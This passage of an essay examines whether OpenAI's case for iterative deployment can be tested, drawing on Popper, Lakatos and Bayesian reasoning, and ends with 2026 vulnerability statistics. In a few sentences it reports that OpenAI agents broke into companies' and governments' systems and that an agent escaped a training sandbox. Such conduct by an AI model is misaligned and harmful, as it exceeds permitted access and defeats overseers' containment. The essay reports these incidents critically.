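# Vague terms and protective assumptions in OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

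## What does OpenAI claim when it defends iterative deployment?

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's policy of releasing successively stronger AI systems and using what it learns from each release to make the next ones safer. OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the GPT language models that power it. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI argues that letting people use the weaker systems it builds on the way to AGI, and watching what goes wrong, is safer than keeping those systems in the laboratory until it trusts them.

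In *Ten years* (2025), an essay for OpenAI's anniversary, chief executive Sam Altman called iterative deployment "one of our best decisions ever" and said that it had been controversial at the time but had since become the industry standard. The fact that other companies copied it is not evidence that it made anything safer. OpenAI makes the safety argument in three texts published between 2023 and 2026, and the wording changes from one to the next in ways that matter.

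### The argument in OpenAI's words

OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT came out. It wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made planning in a vacuum very difficult. A developer therefore had to learn from systems in use, and OpenAI thought the best way to handle deployment was a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". By releasing less powerful versions first, the company hoped to minimise situations in which it would have only one chance to get things right.

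In the 2023 text, OpenAI also argued that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. OpenAI said this would also let society work out what it wants "while the stakes are relatively low". In that sentence, the low stakes are those of society's deliberations, and OpenAI was not yet referring to its own errors.

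Altman made the connection a month later in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, six days after the release of GPT-4. "We want to make our mistakes while the stakes are low," he said, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He also wanted a "very tight feedback loop" between safety theory and experience, and said part of the reason for deploying was "to get the world to have time to adapt". His example was political bias. He said he was not proud of the bias in the first ChatGPT, which was built on GPT-3.5, but that many of the outside critics who had complained about it found GPT-4 much better. He acknowledged that many people in AI safety think deploying like this is "really bad".

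By March 2025, OpenAI was basing its argument on a theory of how AI progresses. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it said it had once pictured AGI as a single discontinuous moment but now saw the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous in this sense, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The argument depends heavily on that assumption. OpenAI listed three purposes for iterative deployment: to improve its understanding of safety and misuse, to "give society time to adapt to changes", and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. It concluded that, in the continuous view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It attributed its initial refusal to release GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to the older way of thinking. Its former policy lead Miles Brundage disputed that account, Fortune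 (2025) reported.

The latest of the three statements is *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), signed by Altman and dated 26 April 2026. He wrote that society needs to "contend with each successive level of AI capability", understand it and integrate it. "Society and technology co-evolve", he added, "and that requires time." He put this under the heading of resilience and called it an expansion of the older strategy. His examples are organised efforts to create defences that work against any new pathogen and to use strong models quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure.

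In 2023 and 2025 OpenAI presented time as something that gradual release gives to society. In 2026 Altman wrote that society requires time, but he did not say whether gradual release provides enough of it. OpenAI also stopped describing the stakes as low. It wrote in 2025 that "the stakes grow higher" as AI becomes more powerful, and *Our principles* has no counterpart to the 2023 phrase about low stakes. These later texts are consistent with that phrase, since the word "while" implied that the period of low stakes would end, but OpenAI never gave a date or a capability level for its end.

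Altman was still making the argument in November 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into the systems of several companies and governments. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), he described these incidents as learning experiences at the New York Times's DealBook Summit on 18 November, defended iterative deployment by name, and maintained that the only way OpenAI knows of making the technology safe is to face reality. Katz's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (2026) quotes him as saying at the same event that "more caution, not less caution, is warranted" in the race between developers. Altman tends to go further in speech than the company does in print. The 2023 text calls iteration the "best way", whereas he spoke to Fridman, and again at DealBook, of the only way he or OpenAI knew.

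### A policy, a set of factual claims and a comparison

These texts mix three things, and evidence bears on each differently. The first is a policy of releasing systems in steps, weaker ones before stronger ones. A policy can be wise or foolish, and OpenAI can follow it or depart from it, but it can't be true or false. The second is a set of factual claims about what happens when a developer follows the policy: failures surface early, the developer corrects them, and society copes. The third is the claim that this approach is safer than holding systems back.

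The policy is broader than the phrase "iterative deployment" suggests, and it has never meant releasing a model the day training ends. Altman told Fridman that OpenAI finished GPT-4 the summer before its public release in March and immediately began giving it to red-teamers, who attack a system to find its faults. In Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), he told students that he expects the steps to become finer as models grow more advanced. OpenAI's 2025 text lists further options for cases where the risks outgrow the benefits. The company might deploy only into constrained environments, deploy only to trusted users, or release tools and technologies that the AI has developed without releasing the AI itself. The text includes this last option in its section on iterative deployment, although it looks a lot like not deploying the model.

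The factual claims, as distinct from the policy, are what the word "doctrine" will stand for here. OpenAI has never set them out as a list. Put in order, they form a chain of five:

1. Real use brings out failures that OpenAI's own tests would have missed.
2. These failures appear early, while the systems are still weak enough for the harm to stay small.
3. OpenAI learns from each failure and corrects it quickly.
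4. What OpenAI learns from one system still holds for the next, stronger one.
5. People and institutions use the time that gradual release gives them to understand each new level of capability and to cope with it.

Claim 1 appears most clearly in OpenAI's statements. Altman told Fridman that the outside world discovers things in every new model that the company "could have never done internally", and the 2025 text makes real-world testing a requirement for safe AGI. Claim 3 is the feedback loop. Claim 4 comes almost word for word from the passage on the continuous world.

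Claims 2 and 5 take more reconstruction, because OpenAI mostly words them so that they assert less than the argument needs. "We want to make our mistakes while the stakes are low" expresses a wish, which can't be shown to be false, and it supports the policy only if mistakes made under the policy do little harm. Similarly, society could be given time to adapt and do nothing with it, and only the adapting would make the world safer. OpenAI came close to asserting outright that society does adapt once, in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which says that "society finds ways to co-evolve with the technology", a factual claim that could be wrong.

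The bias example shows how the first four links are meant to fit together. Users found a fault that OpenAI had not dealt with before launch, the fault was embarrassing but did little damage, and the next model improved on it within a few months. The example is fair but easy, because users can see a biased answer and anyone can put the same question to the new model and compare. A failure that users cannot see, or that does its damage the first time it happens, would be a much harder test of claims 1 and 2.

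Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. For example, OpenAI might find and fix a fault within a day, which is all claim 3 requires, but only after the fault had done serious harm, which claim 2 rules out. The doctrine would be weakened most if claim 4 were false, because if lessons do not carry over, even a perfect record with today's systems is little evidence about future ones. OpenAI has itself hedged claim 4, writing in 2025 that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive for future systems".

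Claim 5 is somewhat independent of the others. OpenAI could learn all it can from its releases and still put them out faster than schools, courts or hospitals can respond. Society might also cope well with releases from a developer that learns nothing from them.

### Safer than what?

The comparison between iterative deployment and its alternative is the part OpenAI argues for least, and it depends heavily on what the alternative is. In 2023 the alternative was a sudden transition. The case for gradual release is strong when compared with a developer that improves its systems in private for years and then releases the result all at once. The world would meet the same capability with no warning, and the developer would have no experience of how people use or abuse it.

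Few people who want OpenAI to hold back have a sudden jump in mind. A developer can also hold back by testing a finished model for another year or by training the next one more slowly, and neither has to end in a sudden jump. OpenAI partly agreed in 2023, when it wrote that a slower takeoff (the period in which AI systems come to speed up their own progress) is easier to make safe, and that coordination among developers to slow down at critical junctures will likely be important.

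In the Fridman interview, Altman responded to the suggestion of simply waiting. He sorted possible futures by whether the takeoff starts soon or late and whether it is fast or slow, and judged an early start with a slow takeoff to be the most likely good outcome. He thought a slow takeoff is harder to get if it starts later. If he is right, delay gives people more time now but less time later, when it is more valuable. He did not explain in the interview why he expects this, though much of the comparison depends on it.

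All five claims describe benefits of releasing in steps, but the 2023 text also lists three harms that deployment can do: it can empower malicious actors, create social and economic disruption, and accelerate an unsafe race. If those harms were large enough, all five claims could be true and the comparison could still be false. The racing harm is a particular problem for claim 5, because a release that spurs competitors to hurry shortens the time that gradual release is supposed to provide.

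OpenAI has acknowledged that a single release settles little. In 2025 it wrote that the launch of ChatGPT was "a Rorschach test for many in the field": people who expected discontinuous progress saw a setback for safety, while people who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn. That description seems right, but it also means that the company's most famous deployment persuaded hardly anyone who didn't already expect continuous progress.

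The policy could still be justified if the safety claims were wrong. One of the three purposes OpenAI gave for it in 2025 was to put the benefits of AI into people's hands, and someone could support step-by-step release for that reason alone while rejecting claims 1 to 5.

### What OpenAI says could change its mind

OpenAI does not present these claims as certain. In 2023 it wrote that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift, in which case it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". In 2025 it said it was "open to being wrong about our expectation on how progress will unfold" and about its approach. Altman wrote in *Our principles* that gradual adaptation was not meant as OpenAI's "only safety strategy", because the company also has to make safe systems and keep working on technical alignment, which means getting AI systems to act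 as people intend. He expected periods in which developers and governments would have to solve serious safety problems together before going further, and promised that OpenAI would "learn quickly and course-correct".

These are real concessions, and a company that wanted only to sell its products could have left them out. But OpenAI never names, in any of the three texts, an observation that would trigger the change. In the 2023 passage, it lists kinds of harm that could outweigh the benefits, but doesn't say how much of any harm would be enough or who would decide. The closest it comes to a measurable criterion there is saying that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase. Altman repeated the idea to Fridman, but OpenAI gave no unit for either quantity.

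OpenAI does have criteria for deciding whether to release a particular model. The 2025 text refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, the company's document on how it evaluates models before deployment, for "clear deployment criteria". If a model fails them, OpenAI can hold it back or add safeguards without having to revise its belief that releasing in steps is safer than holding back. OpenAI set another limit in *AI progress and recommendations*, where it wrote that no one should deploy superintelligent systems (systems far more capable than people) without being able to robustly align and control them. That rules out releasing the most dangerous systems in order to learn how to make them safe, but it leaves open what would count as evidence against iterative deployment for less capable systems.

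In late 2026 OpenAI came somewhat closer to stating what would trigger a slowdown or pause. In a policy statement that year, it promised to advocate international approaches to determining "when and how development should slow or stop". On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They reported that OpenAI had already paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running AI systems.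 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check that laboratories obey it, or what would happen if a laboratory did not.

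## How can vague words and added assumptions protect a claim from evidence?

OpenAI has promised to change course if it turns out to be wrong about iterative deployment, but it has never named an observation that would convince it that it was wrong. Philosophers of science have studied this kind of problem since the 1930s. They found that a claim can be worded too loosely for any result to contradict it, and that even an exact claim can survive a failed prediction if its defenders blame the failure on something else. Physicists and chemists have defended their theories this way many times, sometimes rightly.

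### Claims that no observation can contradict

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that no number of observations can prove a general law, but a single one can contradict it. One black swan disproves "all swans are white". He therefore proposed calling a theory scientific only if its supporters are prepared to specify in advance a result that would count against it. *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), by Popper's colleague and critic Imre Lakatos, quotes his rule that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". Popper also saw this as a matter of honesty. Lakatos's *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) summarises Popper's view that an honest thinker specifies precisely the conditions for giving up a position rather than trying to entrench it.

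Sometimes the form of a sentence rules out refutation, however open-minded its author is. John Watkins, a follower of Popper at the London School of Economics, analysed one such form in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957). He looked at "all-and-some" statements, which assert that for every X there exists some Y. "Everybody has a mother" is testable because we know where to look. We can trace a person's life back to the umbilical cord, and either it led to a mother or the person began in a test tube. With "Everybody has a soul-mate somewhere", we don't know where to look. Someone who searches for forty years and finds nobody has not contradicted it, since the soul-mate may live in the next town.

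The same thing happens with time. Take the claim that for every level of AI capability there is some time at which society has adapted to it, or in symbols:

∀c ∃t Adapted(c, t)

However badly schools and courts are coping today, the time *t* may still lie ahead, so no finite period of observation contradicts the claim. Adding a limit, such as "within two years of release", makes it refutable, because anyone can check after two years. Watkins gave the example of a man searching for a cure. If he gives up after three fruitless years, he has in effect tested and refuted the hypothesis that three years of hard research would find one. If he keeps searching whatever happens, the existence of a cure has become an article of faith for him.

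The limit also has to be reasonably close. Watkins imagined looking for a mermaid in a given region. If she is there and you search the whole region, you will certainly see her. If you can search only a tenth of it, your chance is 0.1, and that chance approaches zero as the region grows without bound. Similarly, a fifty-year deadline would make a claim about adaptation refutable in principle, but too late to help anyone deciding whether to release the next model. OpenAI's 2025 sentence that "society finds ways to co-evolve with the technology" is an all-and-some statement with no deadline.

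Watkins did not think such statements meaningless. They are true or false even if nobody can find out which, and they can be useful: a researcher convinced that every disease has a cure may look harder than one who isn't. Watkins (1958) returned to doctrines of this kind and their influence in *Confirmable and Influential Metaphysics*. But favourable cases give these statements little support, because such cases are too easy to find. If a house is supposed to be haunted, a rustle in the night seems to confirm it, and a quiet night doesn't count against it, since ghosts are often invisible. Watkins recommended asking about counterexamples instead. Someone who wants to know whether all swans are white should ask the keeper of a swannery whether he has ever seen one that wasn't, rather than how many white ones he has seen. Similarly, a list of faults that OpenAI found and fixed, however long,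 is only a count of favourable cases. The failures it found late or could not fix are much better evidence.

### Why a failed prediction leaves a choice of culprits

Suppose a claim is precise and its prediction fails. Popper's early picture suggests that its supporters should now drop it, but the logic is less simple. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that physicists never test a hypothesis alone. They derive a prediction from it together with other assumptions, about the instruments, the conditions of the experiment and the absence of interference. Write H for the claim under test, A₁ to Aₙ for these auxiliary assumptions, and O for the predicted observation:

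- If H and A₁ and … and Aₙ, then O.
- Not O.
- Therefore, not (H and A₁ and … and Aₙ).

The conclusion is only that at least one item in the bracket is false, and it could be H or any of the assumptions. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further and argued that people can hold any statement true, whatever they observe, if they make drastic enough changes elsewhere in their beliefs. Philosophers call the combined idea the Duhem–Quine thesis.

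Lakatos used a piece of thread to illustrate how added assumptions can protect a theory. The theory implies that a thread breaks when the load exceeds its strength. Somebody hangs two pounds on a thread that can carry one, and it doesn't break. The theorist can suppose that a hidden magnet in the ceiling held the weight up, that the thread was damp and therefore stronger, or that the scales were wrong. The theorist can also suppose that the thread did break, and that the laboratory assistants lied about it because they disliked the professor's politics. Finally, the theorist can declare that it was a "superthread" rather than a thread, and that superthreads never break.

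Claims about AI models work the same way. Let H be the claim that what OpenAI learns from one model makes the next one safer, and suppose we predict from H that the next model will give fewer politically biased answers. The prediction follows only if the test questions measure the bias users complain about, OpenAI tried to reduce that bias, and nothing else in the new model's training brought it back. If GPT-4 had turned out more biased than its predecessor, OpenAI could have kept H by rejecting any of these three assumptions, and it might have been right to do so.

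Lakatos did not think it follows that anyone can believe anything. He accepted as trivially true the weak version of the thesis, that an experiment cannot refute a single hypothesis in isolation, but he rejected the strong version, that there is no rational way to choose among the possible repairs.

One fairly good way to decide whether a suspected assumption is at fault is to test it separately. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018), a review of how people protect their beliefs, recounts a 1920s dispute between the physicists Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson. Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen, which indicated that bombarded atoms were emitting particles, while Rutherford's assistants saw none. Rutherford's side could have called the other laboratory unreliable without testing it. Instead, his colleague James Chadwick provided evidence that it was unreliable by showing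 that Pettersson's assistants reported flashes at the same rate even when the apparatus could not have been producing any particles. Similarly, a developer that blames a bad result on a misconfigured test can correct the configuration, run the test again and publish the result.

### Vagueness and rescue are different faults

A vague claim makes no definite prediction that could fail, so its supporters don't have to defend it. When a claim does make a definite prediction and the prediction fails, supporters can still protect the claim by adding an assumption that explains the failure away, which is called an auxiliary rescue. People often call both problems "unfalsifiability", but they need different remedies.

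If a developer promises to correct serious faults quickly and then takes forty days to correct one, we can't tell whether it has broken the promise, because nobody agreed what "quickly" meant. The developer and a critic could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether forty days is quick for that kind of problem. OpenAI's phrases "tight feedback loop" and "while the stakes are relatively low" have the same problem. Specifying a unit, a number and a starting point would fix it.

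If the developer had instead promised fourteen days, taking forty would clearly break the promise. The developer might explain, perhaps truthfully, that an outage had kept its engineers busy. But the promise assumed that no outage would occur, and the developer mentioned this assumption only when it became useful. Listing the assumptions beforehand, with some indication of how likely each was to hold, would have helped in a way that more precise wording would not.

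Vague words also make a claim easier to rescue. Our developer could keep the fourteen-day figure and say that the fault was not really *serious*. As in the superthread example, the developer would be changing a word's meaning after seeing the result, to exclude a case that counts against the claim. Lakatos called this a content-decreasing reinterpretation, because the claim now covers less than before. It is harder to spot than an outright excuse because the wording of the claim stays the same.

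Vagueness can come from inexperience rather than evasion. When OpenAI wrote about feedback loops in February 2023, it had been running ChatGPT for about three months, and any figure it gave for the speed of corrections would have been partly a guess. Lakatos remarked that even the central ideas of a scientific programme develop slowly, through trial and error. That is a reason to be patient with a new doctrine, but it becomes weaker with each release.

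### When a rescue is respectable

After the discovery of Uranus in 1781, astronomers found that its orbit differed slightly from what Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams worked out that the pull of an unknown planet could explain the difference, and a year later observers found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan. Astronomers reported sightings, but Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit without it. Gershman uses the two cases to show that an assumption added to protect a theory is hard to judge when first proposed, since Le Verrier's reasoning was much the same both times.

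The two cases differ in what happened next, and Lakatos built a general theory on that idea in a 1970 essay, reprinted in the 1978 collection. He argued that philosophers should judge research programmes, meaning series of theories developed over time, rather than single theories. A programme has a *hard core* of claims its supporters have decided not to give up. For Newton's followers, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions surrounds the core, and supporters change the belt when a prediction fails. For iterative deployment, the core claim is that releasing in steps is safer than holding back, and the chain of claims about early failures, corrections and adaptation connects it to things people could observe.

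In Lakatos's view every programme has a protective belt, so having one is not a fault. A programme is *progressive* if changes to its belt lead to new and unexpected predictions, some of which observers then confirm, and *degenerating* if the changes only accommodate what has already happened. The discovery of Neptune is a model of progressive change, because astronomers used the added assumption of an unseen planet to predict where to look, and they found the planet there. Lakatos asked that each change add some new prediction, but only that one of these come true "every now and then".

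He also separated three kinds of ad hoc change, which he numbered:

- An *ad hoc₁* change adds no new prediction. The superthread is an example, since nothing follows from it about any other thread.
- An *ad hoc₂* change adds new predictions, but observers confirm none of them. Vulcan belongs here. Le Verrier took a real risk with it and lost.
- An *ad hoc₃* change may add predictions that come true, but it does not grow out of the programme's own guiding ideas. Somebody has simply bolted it on.

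The usual complaint that a change is ad hoc covers ad hoc₁ and ad hoc₂ changes, which remove a conflict with the evidence without adding a confirmed prediction. Ad hoc₃ changes are subtler because they can lead to confirmed predictions that don't support the core claim. Suppose that after a bad incident a developer decided to keep its next model in the laboratory for an extra year of testing, predicted fewer incidents as a result, and was right. The developer would have succeeded by holding the model back, which is the alternative that the core claim of iterative deployment is supposed to beat, so the success would not be evidence for step-by-step release.

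Lakatos was lenient towards research programmes in trouble, and some historical cases support him. When Newton published his theory, it was common knowledge that it could not properly explain the motion of the moon. In 1815 the physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, but chemists kept measuring fractional weights. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the idea had no foundation. In the twentieth century, Rutherford's school finally showed that many supposedly pure elements are mixtures of atoms that behave alike chemically but differ in weight. So the chemists who gave up on Prout's idea in 1860 were wrong in an important sense, even though the measurements supported them.

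Lakatos concluded from cases like these that scientists do not, and should not, abandon a programme just because it faces contrary evidence. They abandon it when a rival programme explains its successes and also predicts new facts, some of which have been confirmed. This standard applies to OpenAI's critics too. A list of incidents shows that releasing in steps has drawbacks. To challenge the core claim, critics also need to compare those incidents with what would have happened under some form of holding back, and give reasons to think it would have done better.

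Lakatos set no deadline for a degenerating programme to recover, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's standards therefore never require anyone to give one up. This patience does little harm in a dispute over atomic weights, where a chemist who clings to a theory too long wastes mainly his own career. It is a poor guide for an AI developer, because clinging too long to a mistaken view of what makes releases safe puts other people at risk.

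The American psychologist Paul Meehl argued in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) that a theory is worth defending in Lakatos's way only if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions that came true. Its supporters may then adjust its outer parts, provided the adjustments follow from the core ideas and lead to something new. Vague successes give little reason to defend a theory in this way. GPT-4 pleased many critics of the earlier model's bias, which counts in OpenAI's favour, but nobody had said beforehand how large the improvement would be, and any competent developer that had heard the complaints would have expected to improve. A correct forecast that bias on a named test would halve by a given date would have been much stronger evidence.

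### What one excuse costs, and what several cost

Probability theory offers a rough way to measure this protection. Under Bayes' rule, a person revises the probability of a claim according to how strongly the claim led them to expect the evidence. The philosopher Michael Strevens applied the rule to auxiliary assumptions in 2001, and Gershman explains Strevens's result. The figures below are invented to illustrate the pattern.

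Suppose the core claim H starts with a probability of 0.8, an auxiliary assumption A starts with a probability of 0.5, and the two are independent. If both are true, a bad result E is impossible. Otherwise, E has a probability of 0.5. Now suppose that E happens.

| Possibility | Probability before E | Probability of E | Probability after E |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true, A true | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| H true, A false | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
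| H false, A true | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| H false, A false | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

To get the last column, multiply the two columns before it and divide by their total, 0.30. The core claim falls from 0.80 to 0.67. The assumption falls from 0.50 to 0.17 and takes most of the blame, simply because it was the weaker of the two to begin with. Someone who responds to E by saying "A must have been wrong" is reasoning quite correctly. The general formula is:

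P(H | E) = P(H) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(H) × P(A))

If the defenders replace A with a new assumption, also with a probability of 0.5, and the new prediction fails too, the probability of H drops from 0.67 to 0.50. After a third failure with a third assumption, it is 0.33. The odds in favour of H start at 4 to 1 and halve with each failure, to 2 to 1, then 1 to 1, then 1 to 2. One failure explained away like this lowers the probability of H only a little, but several lower it a lot, even when each excuse looks reasonable by itself. A person who judges each incident separately will miss this.

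How far a failure lowers confidence in H depends heavily on how firmly people believed assumption A beforehand. If A had started at 0.9, a single failure would have taken H from 0.80 down to 0.29, but if A had started at 0.1, H would have fallen only to 0.78. People may therefore be tempted to say afterwards that they were never very sure of the assumption. Writing down their confidence in advance guards against this. A developer that says it is 90 per cent sure its monitoring would catch a certain failure can't later claim it thought the monitoring was unlikely to work.

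If the defenders blame the same assumption, A, every time, later failures of the same kind leave the probability of H at 0.67, because the first failure already ruled out the combination of H and A. But in this example H leads to a firm prediction only with the help of A, so defenders who keep blaming A without replacing it have stopped predicting anything.

The same arithmetic covers vagueness and progressive change. If a vague prediction would come true about as often whether H is true or false, its success hardly changes the probability of H. Suppose that, after the first failure, the defenders add a new assumption with a probability of 0.5 and use it to predict something surprising, which is certain to be observed if H and the new assumption are both true and has only a 5 per cent chance otherwise. If the prediction comes true, H rises from 0.67 to about 0.95, well above where it started.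 This is roughly what happened with Neptune. If the prediction fails, H falls to 0.50, as before.

This kind of calculation is limited because real assumptions are rarely independent, and nobody can say with authority that OpenAI's core claim has a probability of 0.8. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that the Bayesian approach does not settle which hypothesis deserves the blame, although scientists often do. That seems fair, because the formula shows how to divide the blame only after someone has supplied the starting probabilities, which are usually what people disagree about. An independent check like Chadwick's is more useful than adjusting those numbers.

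Gershman argues, more charitably, that resisting contrary evidence is not in itself irrational or dishonest. In a 1979 experiment he discusses, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Each group came away more convinced of its original view. Psychologists long treated this as bias, but Gershman cites later work showing that readers who already suspect researchers of slanting their findings could reach the same result by sound reasoning. The people who drew opposite lessons from the launch of ChatGPT may also have been reasoning soundly and in good faith. Changing either side's mind would have taken a prediction that both had agreed on beforehand.

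### But a policy is not a theory

A defender of OpenAI might say that all of this misses the point, because iterative deployment is a policy and nobody refutes a policy.

Iterative deployment is a policy rather than a theory, but OpenAI defends it with a chain of factual claims, and evidence can bear on each of them. Lakatos thought that his distinction between progressive and degenerating changes could apply to "any sort of rational discussion", and scholars in other fields have used it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, at most ten of the 33 papers that cited him in the first weeks of 2015 were straightforward philosophy, and the others included research on public policy and the development of technology. Those scholars may not have used his ideas well, but applying them to policies is at least familiar.

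The objection is partly right, because a drop in the probability of the core claim does not automatically make the policy wrong. If the alternatives were bad enough, it could be reasonable to keep releasing in steps even with a probability of 0.33, just as a patient may accept a treatment that will probably fail. But the defence of the policy would then rest on how bad the alternatives are, and OpenAI could no longer present the safety benefits as something it had learned from experience.

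Popper also wrote about policy, and his view was close to OpenAI's. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he attacked attempts to redesign a whole society from a blueprint and recommended "piecemeal social engineering", or reforming one institution at a time. His examples included health insurance and unemployment insurance. He argued that if a small reform goes wrong, the damage is limited and people can repair it without great difficulty, an argument OpenAI could also make for iterative deployment.

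In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), however, Popper wrote that the piecemeal reformer compares the results he expected with the results he got, which he can do only if he has said what he expected. The reformer also watches for unwanted side effects and avoids changes so large and complicated that he can't tell what caused what. A new AI model can easily break that last condition, since it may bring new training data, abilities and safeguards, along with millions of new users, all at once. So iterative deployment resembles Popper's method only if OpenAI states its expectations before each step and keeps the steps small enough to learn from.

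In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), the American psychologist Donald Campbell used a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut as an example. Road deaths there fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and the governor credited the crackdown. Campbell pointed out that the state had acted because 1955 was an exceptionally bad year, and that a more ordinary year usually follows an exceptionally bad one whatever anyone does. He therefore looked at the figures for earlier years and for neighbouring states before giving the policy any credit. An AI developer could make the same mistake as the governor if it patches a fault in the worst week of complaints and then credits the patch when complaints fall.

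Campbell also explained why officials so rarely welcome such scrutiny. Those he called "trapped administrators" have promised in advance that a reform will work, so an honest evaluation can only hurt them. An "experimental administrator" argues instead that the problem is serious, proposes one remedy, and undertakes to try another if it fails. That commitment is meaningful only if the administrator sets a *failure condition*, a result stated in advance that would show the remedy had not worked. OpenAI has sounded like both. It wrote in 2023 that it might significantly change its plans for deployment, which sounds experimental, but Altman sounded more like a trapped administrator when he looked back in 2025 and called iterative deployment one of the company's best decisions ever.

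## What would show that society had failed to adapt?

No claim in the doctrine is further from having a failure condition than the claim that society uses the time it gains from gradual release. Altman wrote in April 2026 that society must come to terms with each new level of AI capability, but he did not say how anyone could tell whether it had.

Showing that society adapted takes different evidence from showing that it had time to adapt. A release calendar can show that OpenAI left schools a year between two models, but we would have to study the schools to learn whether they used that year to adapt.

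### What the claim leaves open

The word "society" covers courts, schools, workers and the volunteers who maintain free software, and the same model causes them different problems. A bank with a large security team may cope with something that overwhelms a small hospital. Some of OpenAI's writing recognises this. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), its plan for getting AI tools to people who defend computer systems, concedes that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities can't run the most advanced cyber models themselves. OpenAI intends to reach them through intermediaries.

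Whether people have adapted also depends on what they are adapting to. A court that can catch invented citations in a lawyer's filing may still be unable to handle forged video. The capability may also change while people prepare for it. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that its models' scores on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. A company that spent those three months preparing for the August model would have prepared for one much weaker at these exercises than November's.

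A test of whether society had adapted would also need to specify how well it must cope, and by when. A school might count as adapted to chatbots when it has a policy on them, when its teachers follow the policy, or when its pupils write as well as pupils did before. The first could happen years before the last. Without a deadline, a defender can describe each failure along the way as adaptation in progress.

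Finally, almost any institution can cope if it doesn't matter what it gives up. A school can stop chatbots from writing its pupils' essays by replacing all coursework with handwritten exams. Whether that is adaptation or damage depends on how valuable the coursework was, and OpenAI has never said how much loss would be too much.

### Software security in 2026

Software security is a good place to test the claim because newly found flaws are counted. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually register it in a public catalogue, where it receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on such flaws, counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another source counted 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search code for flaws.

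Attackers use only a small share of these flaws, and the recent figures look encouraging. In VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), the number of newly exploited flaws was equal to 1.9% of newly recorded ones in the first half of 2025 and 1.4% in the first half of 2026, and it was still about 1.4% in November. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's Garrity (2026) looked separately at 1,061 flaws found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, roughly the same rate as for all flaws. He judged the impact of AI-assisted discovery "real but modest" and thought that giving defenders advanced models was more likely to help them than to help attackers.

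The absolute numbers look worse. In 2025, VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited flaws. By mid-November 2026 it had added another 1,363, 54% more than in all of 2025, with six weeks left in the year. A hospital has to deal with the flaws attackers use, whatever fraction of all catalogued flaws they make up.

Most of the increase also seems to be recent. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws from January to June. If it counted the same way throughout, it added 868 in the next four and a half months, so the monthly rate rose from about 83 to about 190. The share stayed near 1.4% in those months because exploitation was growing as fast as discovery. Garrity had warned in July that attacks often come months or years after a flaw becomes public, and that it was too early to tell whether exploitation would catch up.

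Other counts rose too, though they cover different flaws and periods. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures from Talos, Cisco's threat research unit. Recorded flaws rose 105% from a year earlier, and additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

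The percentage of recorded flaws that are exploited can also fall without anyone becoming safer. The catalogue's managers have allowed more organisations to issue CVE numbers, which accounts for part of the growth in recorded flaws. The absolute numbers therefore deserve more weight, and Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of these figures, deliberately does not calculate the percentage.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

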